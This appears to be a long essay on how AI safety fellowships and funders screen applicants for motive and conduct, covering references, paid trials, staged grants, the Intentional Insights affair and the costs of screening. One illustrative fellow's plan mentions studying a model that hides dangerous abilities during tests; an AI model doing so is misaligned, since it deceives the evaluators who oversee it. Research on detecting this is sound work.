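A good referee has watched the applicant for months, including when the applicant was not trying to impress anyone. Employers in the field highly value references from such people, but AI safety programmes seem to have published almost nothing on how well references predict later conduct.

Applicants choose referees who like them, and referees have learned to praise everybody. Selectors can learn more from a short call in which they ask a specific question, such as "When did this person last tell you something unwelcome about their own work?" A strong reference would describe a particular event, such as the applicant withdrawing a result two days before a deadline because of a mistake nobody else had noticed, while a weak one would only call the applicant brilliant and deeply committed to AI safety. A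 referee who cannot remember an example may have worked with the applicant too briefly.

It also helps to speak to someone who worked under the applicant, since careerists tend to treat their bosses better than their juniors. Two 20-minute calls for each of 60 finalists would take 40 hours. Selectors should ask the same questions about everyone, and shouldn't give an applicant extra credit because they know the referee.

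### Paid trials

In a paid trial, the applicant does the real job for a few days or weeks. One organisation reported in 2026 that a candidate whose background seemed a poor match excelled in its trial. It credited her good prioritising, thorough work and independent judgement, which her CV would not have shown.

A supervisor can also see how an applicant responds when their own interests conflict with what is best for the project. Halfway through the project, the supervisor might point out that another group has already published much the same result. A strong candidate stops, checks the other work and proposes something smaller that would still be useful, while a weak one carries on and changes the title so that the project looks new.

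Trials reveal habits better than long-term intentions. A careerist who wants the job can behave perfectly for four weeks, and the trial can't show whether he would later leave for three times the salary. Trials are also the most expensive tool, costing about $6,000 per person for four weeks at MATS's stipend, plus a supervisor's time. Many people with jobs, children or visa problems can't take part.

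### What an imperfect test does to the pool

How much selectors can trust a judgement of motive depends on what share of applicants are careerists, as well as on how good the test is. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 applicants are mainly careerist, and that an interviewer flags 60% of them (120 people) and 15% of the other 800 (also 120). Half of the 240 flags are wrong, and the interviewer misses 80 careerists.

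Now suppose that careerists get coaching and interviewers flag only 30% of them. The interviewers then flag 60 careerists and still flag 120 other applicants, so two thirds of the flags are wrong and 140 careerists pass. The last column below assumes that the programme rejects everyone flagged and fills 100 places at random from those who pass.

| Test | Careerists flagged | Others flagged | Wrong flags | Careerists who pass | Careerists among 100 fellows |
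|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | – | 200 | 20 |
| Interview | 120 | 120 | 50% | 80 | 11 |
| Interview after coaching | 60 | 120 | 67% | 140 | 17 |
| Two independent interviewers must agree, no coaching | 72 | 18 | 20% | 128 | 14 |

The interview removes about nine careerists from the cohort before coaching and three after it, and wrongly rejects 120 people in both cases. The harm to those people is in addition to the programme's own loss.

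A flag multiplies the odds that an applicant is a careerist by the share of careerists flagged divided by the share of others flagged. Here that factor is 60/15, or 4. The odds before a flag were 200 to 800, or 1 to 4, so after a flag they are even. Coaching halves the factor to 2, so the odds after a flag are 1 to 2. If only 50 of the 1,000 applicants were careerists, even the uncoached interview would flag 30 of them and about 143 others, so more than four in five flags would be wrong.

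Requiring two interviewers to agree before flagging an applicant cuts the wrong flags from 120 to 18, but lets 128 careerists through instead of 80. These figures hold only if the interviewers make their mistakes independently. If both distrust anyone who mentions salary, the second interviewer adds very little. No AI safety programme has published its own detection rate, so the true figures could be better or worse.

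### A defensible procedure

Before opening any application, a programme should decide whether the role needs mission motivation at all and, if so, what would count as evidence of it. For the interview question about career and usefulness, it might give 2 points for a specific choice that meant giving something up and that someone else can confirm, 1 point for a specific choice without confirmation, and 0 for general statements. If an applicant has never faced such a choice, the programme leaves the question unscored and judges her on the remaining evidence.

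The scoring guide should mention only what applicants did or said. Assessors can check whether an applicant reported contradictory results, but "seems like a careerist" is a guess, and it may reflect an accent, an expensive degree or an honest question about pay. Ambition in the application is also poor evidence of careerism. Wouters found that about half of Dutch medical students had chosen a school mainly for their chances of being selected, yet they were no less motivated than students who had chosen for other reasons.

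Several people should score each applicant separately before they discuss anyone. ERA, a research fellowship that hired 31 people from 631 applications, concluded that one person should mark the same question for all applicants instead of marking whole applications. This makes scores easier to compare, and an applicant's charming first answer cannot influence the marks for their later answers. The programme could assign two markers to the most important questions.

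No single impression of motive should decide the outcome. If one interviewer has doubts, the programme can call another referee or ask the applicant about those doubts directly. It should reject someone for their motives only when two independent pieces of evidence support the same concern, such as a work sample that hid bad results and a former colleague who describes similar behaviour. A proven lie about qualifications can be enough by itself, because it is misconduct rather than an impression.

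Finally, the programme has to record its scores and later find out what people did. Small samples will mislead it. A commenter under *Takeaways from EAF's hiring round* reported that candidates' scores on a general ability test correlated with their other results at .79 for one job and .19 for another, but the samples were four and six people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of .2, a programme needs about 200 people, roughly two MATS cohorts.

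The programme also needs to admit some people with low motive scores, because otherwise it can never learn whether it was right about them. The easiest way is to score two cohorts for motive without using the scores or showing them to mentors, and to reject people only for poor work or proven dishonesty. If the low scorers are still in safety work two years later as often as everyone else, the programme should drop the score.

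## Checking conduct after admission

An applicant who sincerely prefers safety work may feel differently a year later, when she has a higher salary, new colleagues and a reputation to protect. *What just happened?* by Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, describes such pressures. He writes that prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI. He also reread an early post about the field's reluctance to criticise AI companies and found he had voted against it. He thinks he was afraid that safety researchers would alienate OpenAI.

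In the discussion that followed, Jan Kulveit, of the Prague research group Alignment of Complex Systems, argued that people seldom decide to do harm for money. He said their beliefs instead shift until the well-paid job seems harmless or even helpful, and that clever people just find cleverer justifications. One reader replied that he could probably earn ten times as much in capabilities research and wasn't tempted. Kulveit agreed that some people can resist, but said he knew only a few dozen.

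If Kulveit is right, a second interview about motives would reveal little, because someone whose beliefs have shifted will still sincerely say that she cares about AI risk. Her programme would learn more by looking at what she has done with the time and money it gave her.

### Committing in stages

A programme can first trust someone with a little time and money, look at what she does with them, and then decide whether to offer more. The first placement should be short, so that either side can end it without losing much, but it may then be too short to judge her by. MATS said in 2023 that two months were sometimes not enough to tell who was promising, which is why it offered a four-month extension.

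During the placement, a fellow should write down what she intends to do. After one month, MATS required a plan with a threat model (how AI might cause the harm), a theory of change (how the project would help prevent it), and a list of outputs with deadlines. A fellow might write that a model could hide dangerous abilities during tests, that a way of detecting this would let evaluators demand more tests before release, and that she will try her method on three models by week eight. A careerist can write an equally good plan, perhaps with a language model's help, so the plan becomes useful in week eight, when a reviewer can check whether the fellow tried the method and what she did if it failed.

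The programme should hold this review before it offers an extension, and should include someone other than her mentor, because the mentor may want to keep a productive assistant. The reviewers can ask whether she reported failures, and whether any change of plan still addressed the original danger or just led to an easier paper.

Funders can do something similar by paying grants in parts. Suppose a funder makes 100 one-year grants of $200,000 and pays each in two halves. By the midpoint, ten grantees have stopped doing what they proposed, and reviews catch six of them, so the funder keeps $600,000. At four hours each, the 100 reviews cost $40,000 if an hour of staff time costs $100. That is cheap, but it is also ten weeks of full-time work, and grantmakers are among the scarcest people in the field. The funder should therefore have someone other than a grantmaker do the reviews, since checking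 whether grantees did what they proposed takes less judgement than choosing what to fund.

Paying a grant in parts can also hurt honest grantees, who have rent to pay while they wait for a slow reviewer. A funder can avoid this by paying the second half automatically unless the reviewer objects by a fixed date. The funder should also pay for finding out whether a method works, whatever the answer, because a grantee who is paid only if it works has a reason to say that it does.

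At every stage, people should disclose conflicts of interest, meaning personal stakes that could bias their work. A fellow who evaluates a company's model should tell her programme if she owns the company's shares, lives with one of its employees or has applied for a job there. The programme has to ask more than once, because she may not apply for that job until her third month. If she discloses a conflict, the programme can have someone else check her results.

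### Competing for an extension

Fellows who know that a review is coming have a reason to choose work that will look good by then. One commenter on Ngo's post thought that many junior researchers had partly wasted their time on AI control, which Redwood studies, because small grants and training programmes had pushed them to start building by the third day. The commenter suggested they could instead have spent six weeks reading and writing about why senior researchers had chosen the problem, then two more weeks proposing experiments for AI companies to run. The commenter also guessed that mentors would welcome this more than juniors expect. If so, mentors should say so.

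A fellow might have to choose between a quick project worth 1 unit and a deeper one worth 3 on average. The quick one has a 90% chance of producing a visible result before the review, and the deeper one has a 30% chance. If only fellows with visible results get extensions, the quick project triples her chance of getting one. If the reviewers also extend two thirds of the fellows who have no result yet, because they can explain clearly what they learned, her chance with the deeper project rises from 30% to 77%. The quick project would still be safer, at 97%, but choosing the deeper one would lower her chance of an extension by 20 percentage points instead of 60.

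The pressure also depends on how many people get extensions. More than 80% of the MATS fellows who apply for one now succeed, so a fellow mainly has to avoid being among the weakest fifth. A programme that extended only 20% would select more strictly, but it would also give fellows a much stronger reason to choose quick projects. Programmes can also reduce the pressure by separating help from evaluation. *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* describes support staff who did this so that fellows could bring them problems they would have hidden from a mentor.

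### The Intentional Insights case

Intentional Insights was a nonprofit that promoted rational thinking and effective altruism to the public. Anyone screening its head, Gleb Tsipursky, for commitment would probably have been impressed. He had taken a pledge to give to effective charities and said he and his wife paid most of the organisation's budget. Someone who had helped there said Tsipursky had an Intentional Insights tattoo on his forearm.

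His conduct gave a different impression. *Concerns with Intentional Insights* (Kaufman, Lewis and colleagues, 2016) documented that contractors he paid had praised his posts on several websites while posing as strangers, and that he had thanked them without mentioning the payment. When a reader of the forum LessWrong objected, he acknowledged the problem but did nothing about other contractors' comments until readers noticed those too. He also listed the charity Giving What We Can as an active collaborator months after its director had asked him to stop claiming its support.

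Some of his figures were badly wrong. One document implied that each of his articles for another charity, The Life You Can Save, brought in more than 600 donations. He had relied on a reference letter from a former employee for that figure. The charity estimated that all his articles together had led directly to two or three donations.

*Details Behind the InIn Document* (Kaufman, 2016) explains how volunteers assembled this evidence. In August 2016 Kaufman posted about a conversation with Tsipursky, and readers added many other examples in a discussion of more than 500 comments. Volunteers began collecting the evidence in a document and had nearly finished by the end of the month. Working in their spare time, they completed it on 24 October, after about 2,000 edits. They sent Tsipursky drafts twice and made corrections. They also cleared him of buying Facebook likes from fake accounts. He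 had paid Facebook to promote his posts, which accidentally attracted the fake accounts. The volunteers could not agree on what to recommend, so they published only the evidence.

The main effective altruism group on Facebook banned Intentional Insights, and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which ran the movement's main conferences, publicly cut ties with it. One person who helped write the document thought Intentional Insights had also lost donors. *Setting community norms and values*, CEA's response to the affair, reports that CEA staff had discussed banning Tsipursky from the movement's forum for three months. Its writer thought Tsipursky's conduct easily warranted a ban, but CEA was worried about overreaching.

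Ben Kuhn mentioned this case in 2022 when he argued that people can exploit effective altruism fairly easily, but that exposing them conclusively takes enormous amounts of time. The case only partly supports him. If each comment took ten minutes and each edit three, the investigation took about 180 hours. Tsipursky said that his staff and volunteers worked about 1,000 hours a week, so they would have worked 180 hours in about a day. Anyone could have checked the donation figure by asking the charity. Most of the two months went into making the case complete and fair enough to publish.

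But Kuhn is right that the two sides had very different incentives. Tsipursky could repeat a claim in seconds and might gain a donor, while the volunteers gave up their evenings for no reward. A funder is better placed than the volunteers were because it can ask for evidence before it pays. Checking the most impressive figure in each application would probably have exposed this case in an afternoon.

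One reader thought the community's response had been "charitable and systematic in excess of reasonable caution", and Kuhn agreed. People had forgiven each lapse as if it were the first. Programmes can avoid this by recording every problem and every promise to improve, so that whoever deals with the third lapse knows about the first two. They need not decide whether the person means well. One of the document's authors guessed that incompetence and self-serving bias explained most of Tsipursky's behaviour, but thought the community should respond in much the same way whether or not there was malice.

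### When safety researchers advance capabilities

Ngo's main argument in *What just happened?* is about people with much better reputations. He argues that safety researchers did much to advance AI capabilities, and he calls this "pessimization", the tendency of people to bring about the opposite of their stated goals.

At OpenAI, Dario Amodei led the effort to build larger language models, partly on the grounds that safety research needed more capable ones. Several safety-minded researchers worked on WebGPT, which let a model browse the internet, because a model that could look things up might be more honest. Ngo understands that ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, and ChatGPT's release drew many billions of dollars into AI. Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, where he helped start its first large language model and led work on the chatbot Sparrow. Amodei left to co-found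 Anthropic, whose first paper presented building a general-purpose assistant as alignment research.

People often defended such work by saying that someone else would do it anyway. Ngo replies that this person was most likely another safety-minded researcher at another company, making the same excuse. He objects that nobody can reliably check an argument about what would otherwise have happened, so researchers could nearly always find one in favour of the job they already wanted. Their colleagues seldom challenged them because they were afraid to criticise powerful people. Ngo does not claim to know that speeding up AI was bad overall.

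Sam Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, admitted that he would probably have made the same choices as the earlier researchers, and agreed that he should change course if those choices had made things worse. But he thought Ngo had neglected the benefits: today's AI systems cause much less havoc than they could, and people can still follow much of their reasoning. Another commenter said that researchers pessimize a goal only if they leave it worse off than if they had done nothing, and doubted that the field had done this to alignment. Someone else preferred to compare what researchers did with obvious alternatives, such as refusing to do capabilities work, and found the charge more plausible by that standard.

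Some evidence also counts against Ngo's account of their motives. Paul Christiano, who did much of the early work on training models with human feedback, left OpenAI for a small organisation that does alignment theory, an odd choice for someone seeking prestige. After learning from a reply that Eliezer Yudkowsky had praised one of the early papers, Ngo was somewhat more inclined to think the work had been a reasonable bet at the time.

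Amodei, Christiano and Irving were all seriously concerned about AI risk, so a programme that selected for such concern would have admitted them. But their good motives at entry did not show what effects their work would have. Whether Ngo or Marks is right about those effects, the programme would still have needed to check them years later.

Ngo suggests that people should state publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on, and say so when those beliefs turn out to be wrong or they change their minds. A programme could ask its fellows to do this before they take a job. A fellow might write, "I am joining this company because it does not release the most capable models. If it starts to, I will leave or explain why I am staying." The programme could send her this note two years later and ask her to respond. She may have a good answer, but the note would make it harder for her beliefs to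 change without her noticing.

Reviews of this kind tend to miss harm that people avoided. In early 2023, Kulveit's group discussed several ways to make language models more capable, decided not to publish them and worked on other things. It got almost no credit for this and had trouble keeping staff and raising money. One reader proposed that researchers post a hash of each dangerous idea, a string of characters that reveals nothing about the idea but later proves what they had written. Another had considered this but found it took too much work to write up an idea well enough to prove its worth. Reviewers could at least ask fellows what they chose not to publish and why, and count a specific answer as an achievement.

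### Membership, journals and courts

Ngo rejects any central body for judging people because he thinks the field has no institutions reliable enough. He wants individuals to demand honest public discussion and to decide accordingly whom to work for and whom to fund. Oliver Habryka is more open to institutions. Besides formal membership, he has suggested journals or courts, though he hasn't worked out the details. He is open to them partly because he worries about the AI companies' influence on the field. He estimates that the companies employ more than half of its talent, but this depends heavily on how he weights people. If they employed 30% of the field, for example, each of their employees would have to count as much as 2.5 people elsewhere for their share of the talent to be just over half.

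A journal would be the mildest of these checks. It could require authors to disclose who pays them and what shares they own, and it could publish failed experiments. But it could not stop anyone from taking a job or raising money, and many of its best-qualified reviewers would work for the companies.

Formal membership would give the field a way to expel people, but expulsion would affect them very unequally. If funders supported only members, an independent researcher who lives on grants could lose her income, while a company employee would keep his salary, even though Habryka is most worried about the companies. The companies might also control the membership body, because their staff would have a majority if voting followed Habryka's weighting. The body could deny those staff a vote, but then it could hardly claim to speak for the field.

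Members may also try to punish opinions. *The Open Letter*, by Kastner, Kotek and colleagues, discusses a 2020 letter that asked the Linguistic Society of America to revoke the psychologist Steven Pinker's status because the signatories considered his public statements contrary to the society's anti-racist values. In AI safety, people would probably soon ask to expel anyone who works at Anthropic, or anyone who calls for a ban on its research.

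Courts would need investigators and fair procedures. If each case took 180 hours, 20 cases a year would take 3,600 hours, about the work of two full-time staff. The cost is affordable, but finding impartial judges would be harder. After the Intentional Insights affair, Will MacAskill, who then ran the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), proposed a panel to advise the community on such problems. According to CEA's *Advisory panel at CEA* (2017), CEA dropped the plan because it might exceed CEA's role and let a few groups dominate the community.

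The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) instead set up a panel to comment on CEA's own decisions. *Introducing CEA’s Guiding Principles* lists the panel's first four members, including Claire Zabel, who had helped write the document about Tsipursky, and Julia Wise, a CEA employee married to Kaufman. Zabel and Wise would have had to step aside if the panel had judged Tsipursky.

Not having a panel also has drawbacks. A commenter under *Introducing CEA's Guiding Principles* thought CEA had been wrong to back away from one, because the community would again have to rely on individuals to call out harmful behaviour. MacAskill himself had described such community action as slow, unpleasant and potentially unfair.

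Some bodies can already discipline people. When the founders of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, secretly promoted it online in its first year, its board demoted one of them and fined each of them $5,000. A funder can require every organisation it supports to have a board independent enough to do this. For cases that no board will handle, several funders could pay outside investigators to examine only questions of fact, such as false endorsements, invented results and hidden payments. The accused would see the evidence and reply before publication, and each funder would then make its own decision. Such investigators could have dealt with Intentional Insights in a few weeks, but they could not have acted on WebGPT, because its researchers openly told their colleagues what they were building and why they thought it would help.

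## Weighing what screening costs in trust and openness

Checks on motives and conduct also affect people who have done nothing wrong. Some lose a place they deserved, and others learn to say what selectors want to hear. These harms are easy to overlook because most rejected people leave without complaining and some fellows hide their doubts.

### Who gets wrongly rejected

The interview in the earlier invented example flagged equal numbers of honest applicants and careerists. Real interviews would probably misjudge some groups of honest applicants more often than others. Selectors who ask about events and vocabulary learn how long someone has spent around the AI safety community, and may mistake that for sincerity. If such an interview passed 80 of 100 committed insiders, 40 of 100 committed outsiders, and 60 of 100 careerists who had been to a few events, those careerists would be more likely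 to pass than the committed outsiders.

Some of the experienced professionals interviewed in 2026 seem to have faced this problem. Nine did not know which signals selectors were looking for, and three organisations admitted they had trouble judging credentials from outside the field. People advised one product specialist to show initiative by building something, but nobody could say what kind of project would count. Someone with more than 20 years in public health wrote that several people had called former government employees too rigid for AI safety. This person replied that public health workers constantly have to make decisions with too little information.

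Familiarity with the community also seems to be a poor guide to ability. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* found that counting the kinds of AI safety experience applicants listed, such as courses and research programmes, was almost useless for predicting whom mentors would choose. References from AI safety organisations helped people get in, but MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that they did not help predict fellows' later ratings once the central reviewers' scores were known. The 32 fellows with such a reference averaged 7.65 out of 10, against 7.31 for the other 54. The nine fellows with a referee from a science other than AI averaged 7.90, though that group is too small to prove anything.

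Some wrongly rejected people stay in the field, and others leave. Five of the professionals started their own projects, but seven eventually could no longer justify the effort. A student who helps run a university AI safety group described a friend who spent over two hours applying for an introductory course. After being rejected, the friend lost interest and took up ordinary machine-learning engineering. The student's sister never returned to effective altruism after 80,000 Hours turned her down for a careers call.

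The student concluded that the average person is better motivated than many people in AI safety believe. That conclusion rests on a few acquaintances, which is too little evidence to establish it, and someone who sincerely wants to do good may still accept a capabilities job later. But if the student is right, screening for motive is less worthwhile than it looks, because when careerists are rarer, a larger share of the applicants flagged as careerists are flagged wrongly.

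### People without savings or spare time

Kidd has defended paying fellows less than technology interns, because giving up salary is a costly signal that someone shares the programme's values. MATS cut its stipend from $50 an hour to $40 before summer 2023 so that it could support more fellows. The following winter it cut the stipend to $30, after a survey found that 85% of alumni would accept that amount. The other 15% could all afford MATS at the earlier rates. The survey left out people who never applied because they needed more money, so it probably understated how many people the cut would exclude.

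Long applications exclude people too. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* records 31 hours of work, including nine interviews in one week. The writer had an unusual number of interviews, but even half as many would be hard to fit around a full-time job. The people who interviewed the professionals estimated that if 500 candidates each spend four hours applying for one job, they use 2,000 hours in total. If AI wrote 90% of the applications with no effort from the applicants, the rest would still take 200 hours, or five working weeks.

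At least three of the professionals had left stable, well-paid jobs to attempt the move. Three said they could afford it but knew others who could not. Transition grants are meant to help, and three people got a grant or a paid fellowship, but one person who had made the move found the grants hard to understand from outside.

### Professing the expected beliefs

MATS asked applicants for its summer 2026 cohort to rank the risks from AI, and scored each answer by how closely it matched a reference order. Mentors ranked 15.1% of the applicants whose answers were in the best-matching fifth, compared with 3.8% of those in the worst-matching fifth. MATS considers the question an effective screen that takes few resources, and recommends keeping it.

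A strict cut-off would have excluded suitable applicants even if mentors' choices were always right. Mentors ranked about 188 applicants, including 17 from the worst-matching fifth and 23 from the next. Rejecting both fifths on this score alone would have excluded 40 people, or 21% of those whom mentors ranked. The true loss could be larger, because many low scorers never reached the mentors.

Applicants can also learn the expected order. One of the professionals systematically tested different descriptions of the same experience, depending on whether an organisation seemed to want shared beliefs or competence. Most job applicants do something similar. Adjusting their stated opinion of AI risk does more harm, because they may have to keep up the pretence after they get in.

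Suppose 60 of 100 fellows think an AI catastrophe is likely and 40 doubt it, but 30 of the doubters have learned to say they agree. A newcomer will meet 90 people who say a catastrophe is likely. She may reasonably take this as evidence that it is, although a third of them are pretending. The programme can no longer use stated beliefs to tell applicants apart, and its researchers miss objections that might have improved their work.

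There is a little anecdotal evidence that people hide their views. An anonymous reader of Transformer wrote that people who join these organisations but do not accept the prevailing pessimism end up feeling crazy or ostracised. One of the professionals held back criticism of an organisation's hiring because they might later need the organisation as a reference.

Applicants do need to share some beliefs, since someone certain that AI can't cause severe harm has little reason to work on preventing it. But selectors can ask for good reasoning without requiring a particular conclusion. MATS could keep its ranking question and mark only the explanation. A programme could also ask applicants for the best objection to their proposed project. Applicants could get full marks whether they believed or doubted, so they wouldn't gain by pretending.

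### Insularity and the case for a broader movement

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in December 2025, argues that the field escaped the slowness of universities by building its own system of training, funding and publishing, but lost outside scrutiny. Researchers, funders and company staff in the Bay Area often share offices, friends and partners. In such a small circle, a few ideas can dominate. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, considers a surge of interest in one kind of interpretability research misguided, and attributes it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Transformer itself gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder.

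Hiring through existing contacts helps keep outsiders out of the field. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for his team, told Transformer that taking on someone he already knew was much easier than vetting a stranger. This is a sensible way for one busy person to save time, but if every team does it, capable strangers have no team where they can become known.

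Close ties also have advantages. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research said three months in frontier AI are like three years elsewhere, so a paper can be obsolete by the time a conference has reviewed it. Friends can share results within days. The people Transformer interviewed generally thought their colleagues handled conflicts of interest in good faith. A programme could keep these advantages and still reserve some places for applicants nobody on the panel knows.

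In April 2026, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued for a much broader movement. When a 2024 survey asked 17 prominent AI safety experts about the community's mistakes, insularity was one of their main complaints. Alex McCoy, an organiser at the advocacy group Humans First, argues that researchers will never match the AI industry's money and influence unless they ally with people who worry about jobs, surveillance or their children. He says Congress will pass laws on AI anyway, and the groups that take part will shape them.

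Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, opposes building a popular movement. He fears it would try to address everyone's concerns and drop extinction risk, which he thinks should be central. He also thinks a badly run movement could waste the field's two main assets, its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation. A reader of the Transformer article similarly objected that unemployment is a problem for AI governance in general but not for AI safety.

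This dispute is partly about who should set the movement's aims. A parent who wants limits on AI because of what a chatbot told her son can lobby for a useful law even if she has never thought about extinction, so a campaign has no reason to test her motives. Leicht's worry applies more to the people who choose the campaign's demands. An organisation could welcome everyone and ask only those people to commit to its central aim.

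### Three responses to suspected deception

Oliver Habryka's *Paranoia* describes three ways people react when they suspect others are trying to deceive them. He thinks all three are often appropriate, although they can look insane from outside.

When people can't tell which sources to trust, they may take in less information. In 2020, after covid had become a political issue, Habryka ignored almost everything from the US Centers for Disease Control because he couldn't tell its good scientists from the others. Courts keep much evidence from juries for a similar reason. An AI safety funder might read proposals only from people it knows. This would protect the funder from strangers with a polished pitch, but the funder would also stop hearing about problems that its acquaintances have missed.

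People may also purge anyone they distrust. In 1947 President Truman ordered loyalty checks on federal civil servants, and "sympathetic association" with a suspect organisation could count against them. There were real spies. Documents released in 1995 confirmed that Julius Rosenberg, whom the United States executed in 1953, was one. But spies are hard to identify, and innocent people suffer in the search. Habryka warns leaders not to purge so hard that only competent schemers remain.

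A purge can even raise the share of deceivers. Suppose ten of an organisation's 100 staff are deceiving it. If it dismisses 30 honest people who spoke too freely and only one careful deceiver, that share rises from 10% to 13%. The remaining honest staff will have learned to avoid unpopular opinions and the colleagues who hold them.

The third response is to become unpredictable. A programme could change its tests without warning or reject people on a hunch. This would make it harder for imitators to prepare, but also for honest applicants. Grantees who couldn't tell what might anger their funder would avoid risky projects and awkward questions. Random audits have much of the benefit with less of the harm. A funder can announce the rule in advance, such as that it will closely examine one in ten grants, and choose the grants by lot.

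### How people respond to control

Honest people may also work less hard when someone treats them as untrustworthy. Kosfeld and Falk (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested this with a two-player game. The "worker" started with 120 points and the "employer" with none. The worker could give up any number of points, and the employer received two for each. Before the worker chose, the employer could either leave the choice free or require a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the game.

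Most workers gave less when the employer insisted on a minimum, although a purely selfish worker would have given the minimum instead of nothing. The average fell from about 25 points to 12 when the minimum was 5, and from about 23 to 17.5 when it was 10, but hardly changed when it was 20. The lowest minimum did the most damage because it offended generous workers and got very little out of selfish ones. Most of the workers who reacted badly said they saw control as a sign of distrust.

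Later evidence suggests a smaller effect. In a 2012 study, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues repeated the experiment four times. They largely confirmed that control has hidden costs, but found that they were usually too small to make control backfire. FORRT's replication database classes the study's outcome as mixed in its entry *The Hidden Costs of Control*.

Weekly reports could leave a fellowship worse off even if they reduce most fellows' work only slightly. Suppose that without reports, 90 of 100 fellows would do 10 units of useful work each and the other ten would do none. If the reports force those ten to do 4 units each, the programme gains 40 units. If they also make each of the other 90 do 0.5 units less, it loses 45, for a net loss of 5 units.

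Professionals expect to file expense reports for any employer, so they may resent them less than players in a short anonymous game resent a required minimum. Programmes can probably reduce resentment by applying a check to everyone and explaining its purpose beforehand. A programme that questions only the fellow who once worked at a bank is accusing that person, but it can require all fellows to disclose their shares in AI companies without accusing anybody.

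### Whether to publish the criteria

If a programme publishes its selection criteria, honest applicants can prepare and unsuitable people can save their time, but careerists can also learn what to imitate. Even if the criteria are secret, applicants with friends in the programme can ask about them. In the earlier example, 80 committed insiders, 40 committed outsiders and 60 careerists passed the interview. Suppose publishing the criteria raises the numbers of committed outsiders and careerists who pass to 70 each.

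| Criteria | Committed insiders who pass | Committed outsiders who pass | Careerists who pass | Careerists' share of those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret, but careerists have friends inside | 80 | 40 | 60 | 33% |
| Secret, and careerists have no friends inside | 80 | 40 | 30 | 20% |
| Published | 80 | 70 | 70 | 32% |

If careerists could already learn the criteria from friends, publishing the criteria lets in 30 more committed outsiders and leaves the mix almost unchanged. If they could not, publishing raises the careerists' share from 20% to 32%. Secrecy therefore works best for a new programme with few alumni, and becomes less effective every year.

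What the programme publishes also matters. If it says it values people who have repeated someone else's experiment and reported the result honestly, a careerist has to do something useful to imitate them, whereas he could simply copy the correct ranking of AI risks if the programme announced it. A programme can safely publish the qualities it looks for, their weights and some sample questions, while keeping the actual questions secret and changing them for each cohort.

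Unstated rules are particularly unfair. AI-written text seemed to count against applicants for MATS's summer 2026 cohort, although MATS had no clear policy on it. MATS's analysis recommended an explicit policy, partly for fairness.

A programme must also decide whether to name its judges. MATS described how 12 advisers had rated its prospective mentors for winter 2024–25, and gave the advisers' fields and types of employer but not their names. Kidd explained that MATS had promised not to identify advisers without their consent. He compared the system to anonymous peer review, in which reviewers can be honest without fear of reprisals. That fear is reasonable in a small field, where an adviser may later want a job or a grant from someone they rated badly.

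Habryka replied that the statistics MATS had published were not enough for an outsider to check its process. He learned very little from knowing that some advisers worked at AI companies or were interested in AI control. He wanted names, so that individuals would be accountable, and suggested that advisers could choose whether to be public. He also pointed out that anonymous peer review is quite a recent invention, and thought its record was poor.

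MATS later did roughly what he had suggested. It named ten of the 12 advisers, including Buck Shlegeris, Neel Nanda and Marius Hobbhahn, while two asked to stay anonymous. It also said that advisers had to declare conflicts of interest, and that it ignored any ratings they gave themselves. Anyone worried about insularity can now see that well-known figures from the field had a large part in choosing its mentors. The individual ratings are still private, so advisers can still be frank. There is less reason to keep judges' names secret than test questions, because knowing the names doesn't help anyone fake an application.

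### Legal limits

Rejecting people for their beliefs may be illegal in some places. In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 protects job applicants from discrimination over a religious or philosophical belief, or the lack of one. In *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009), an appeal tribunal held that a belief in man-made climate change and the moral duties that follow from it could qualify. The belief must be more than an opinion based on currently available information. A forecast that AI will surpass people by 2030 would probably fail that test, but a conviction that everyone has a duty to prevent human extinction might pass.

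No tribunal seems to have ruled on beliefs about AI risk. An employer can sometimes defend requiring a belief if the job really needs it, which would be easier to show for a campaign's spokesperson than for its accountant. Whether a fellow has the same protection as an employee depends on the fellowship's terms. Asking applicants what they have done is legally safer than asking what they believe.

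Programmes that use software to reject applicants face other rules. Data protection law in Britain and the European Union restricts significant decisions that a computer makes alone, and generally lets people contest them and ask for human review. The EU's AI Act classes software that filters job applications as high-risk. A programme whose language model removes weak applicants, as MATS's did for the summer 2026 cohort, would be wise to have a person check a sample of the rejections and review the application of anyone who asks. All these rules vary by country and change often, so an organiser should take legal advice before designing a test of applicants' beliefs.

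### What unchecked grift costs

A programme that did no checks would lose trust in another way. Donors who discover a few grifters may stop trusting honest grantees too, just as used-car buyers who fear lemons stop paying for good cars. Suppose donors give AI safety $1 billion a year and grifters take 2% of it, or $20 million. If a scandal makes donors give 10% less the following year, the field loses another $100 million, most of which would have gone to honest people. Nobody seems to have measured how much trust the field has lost this way.

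Outsiders already have reasons to doubt the field's sincerity. In the 2024 survey reported by Transformer, Richard Ngo said that an outside observer can't easily tell how far to trust the field's stated motives, especially when they tend to lead to the same outcomes as deliberately seeking power. Daniel Filan, another respondent, compared the leading AI companies to three oil companies whose founders were all deeply worried about climate change. Interviewing fellows about their sincerity would not reassure outsiders, though published accounts, independent boards and prompt correction of false claims might.

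Good checks can also make a field more open. A funder that verifies the main claims in each application and pays in stages can take a chance on someone it has never met.

### Reducing the harm

Programmes can save applicants a lot of time by rejecting them early. Suppose 1,000 people start a ten-hour application and 700 clearly have no chance. Telling those 700 after the first hour instead of the tenth saves them 6,300 hours. A clear rejection is also kinder than vague encouragement. Under the student's essay, a commenter worried that the field keeps drawing people in although it is very hard to get near the core work. Some then find that the easiest way to earn a living is to recruit others.

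Rejected applicants also need to know why. Seven of the professionals considered better feedback one of the field's biggest opportunities for improvement. Candidates often couldn't tell whether they lacked a skill, had explained themselves badly or had applied at the wrong time. At least one organisation has sent shared feedback to everyone rejected at the same stage, which takes far less work than individual letters. A programme could add one line for each person, such as "good enough, but we ran out of places" or "we saw no evidence that you can finish a research project". It should not tell people that they lacked commitment unless it can point to something they did.

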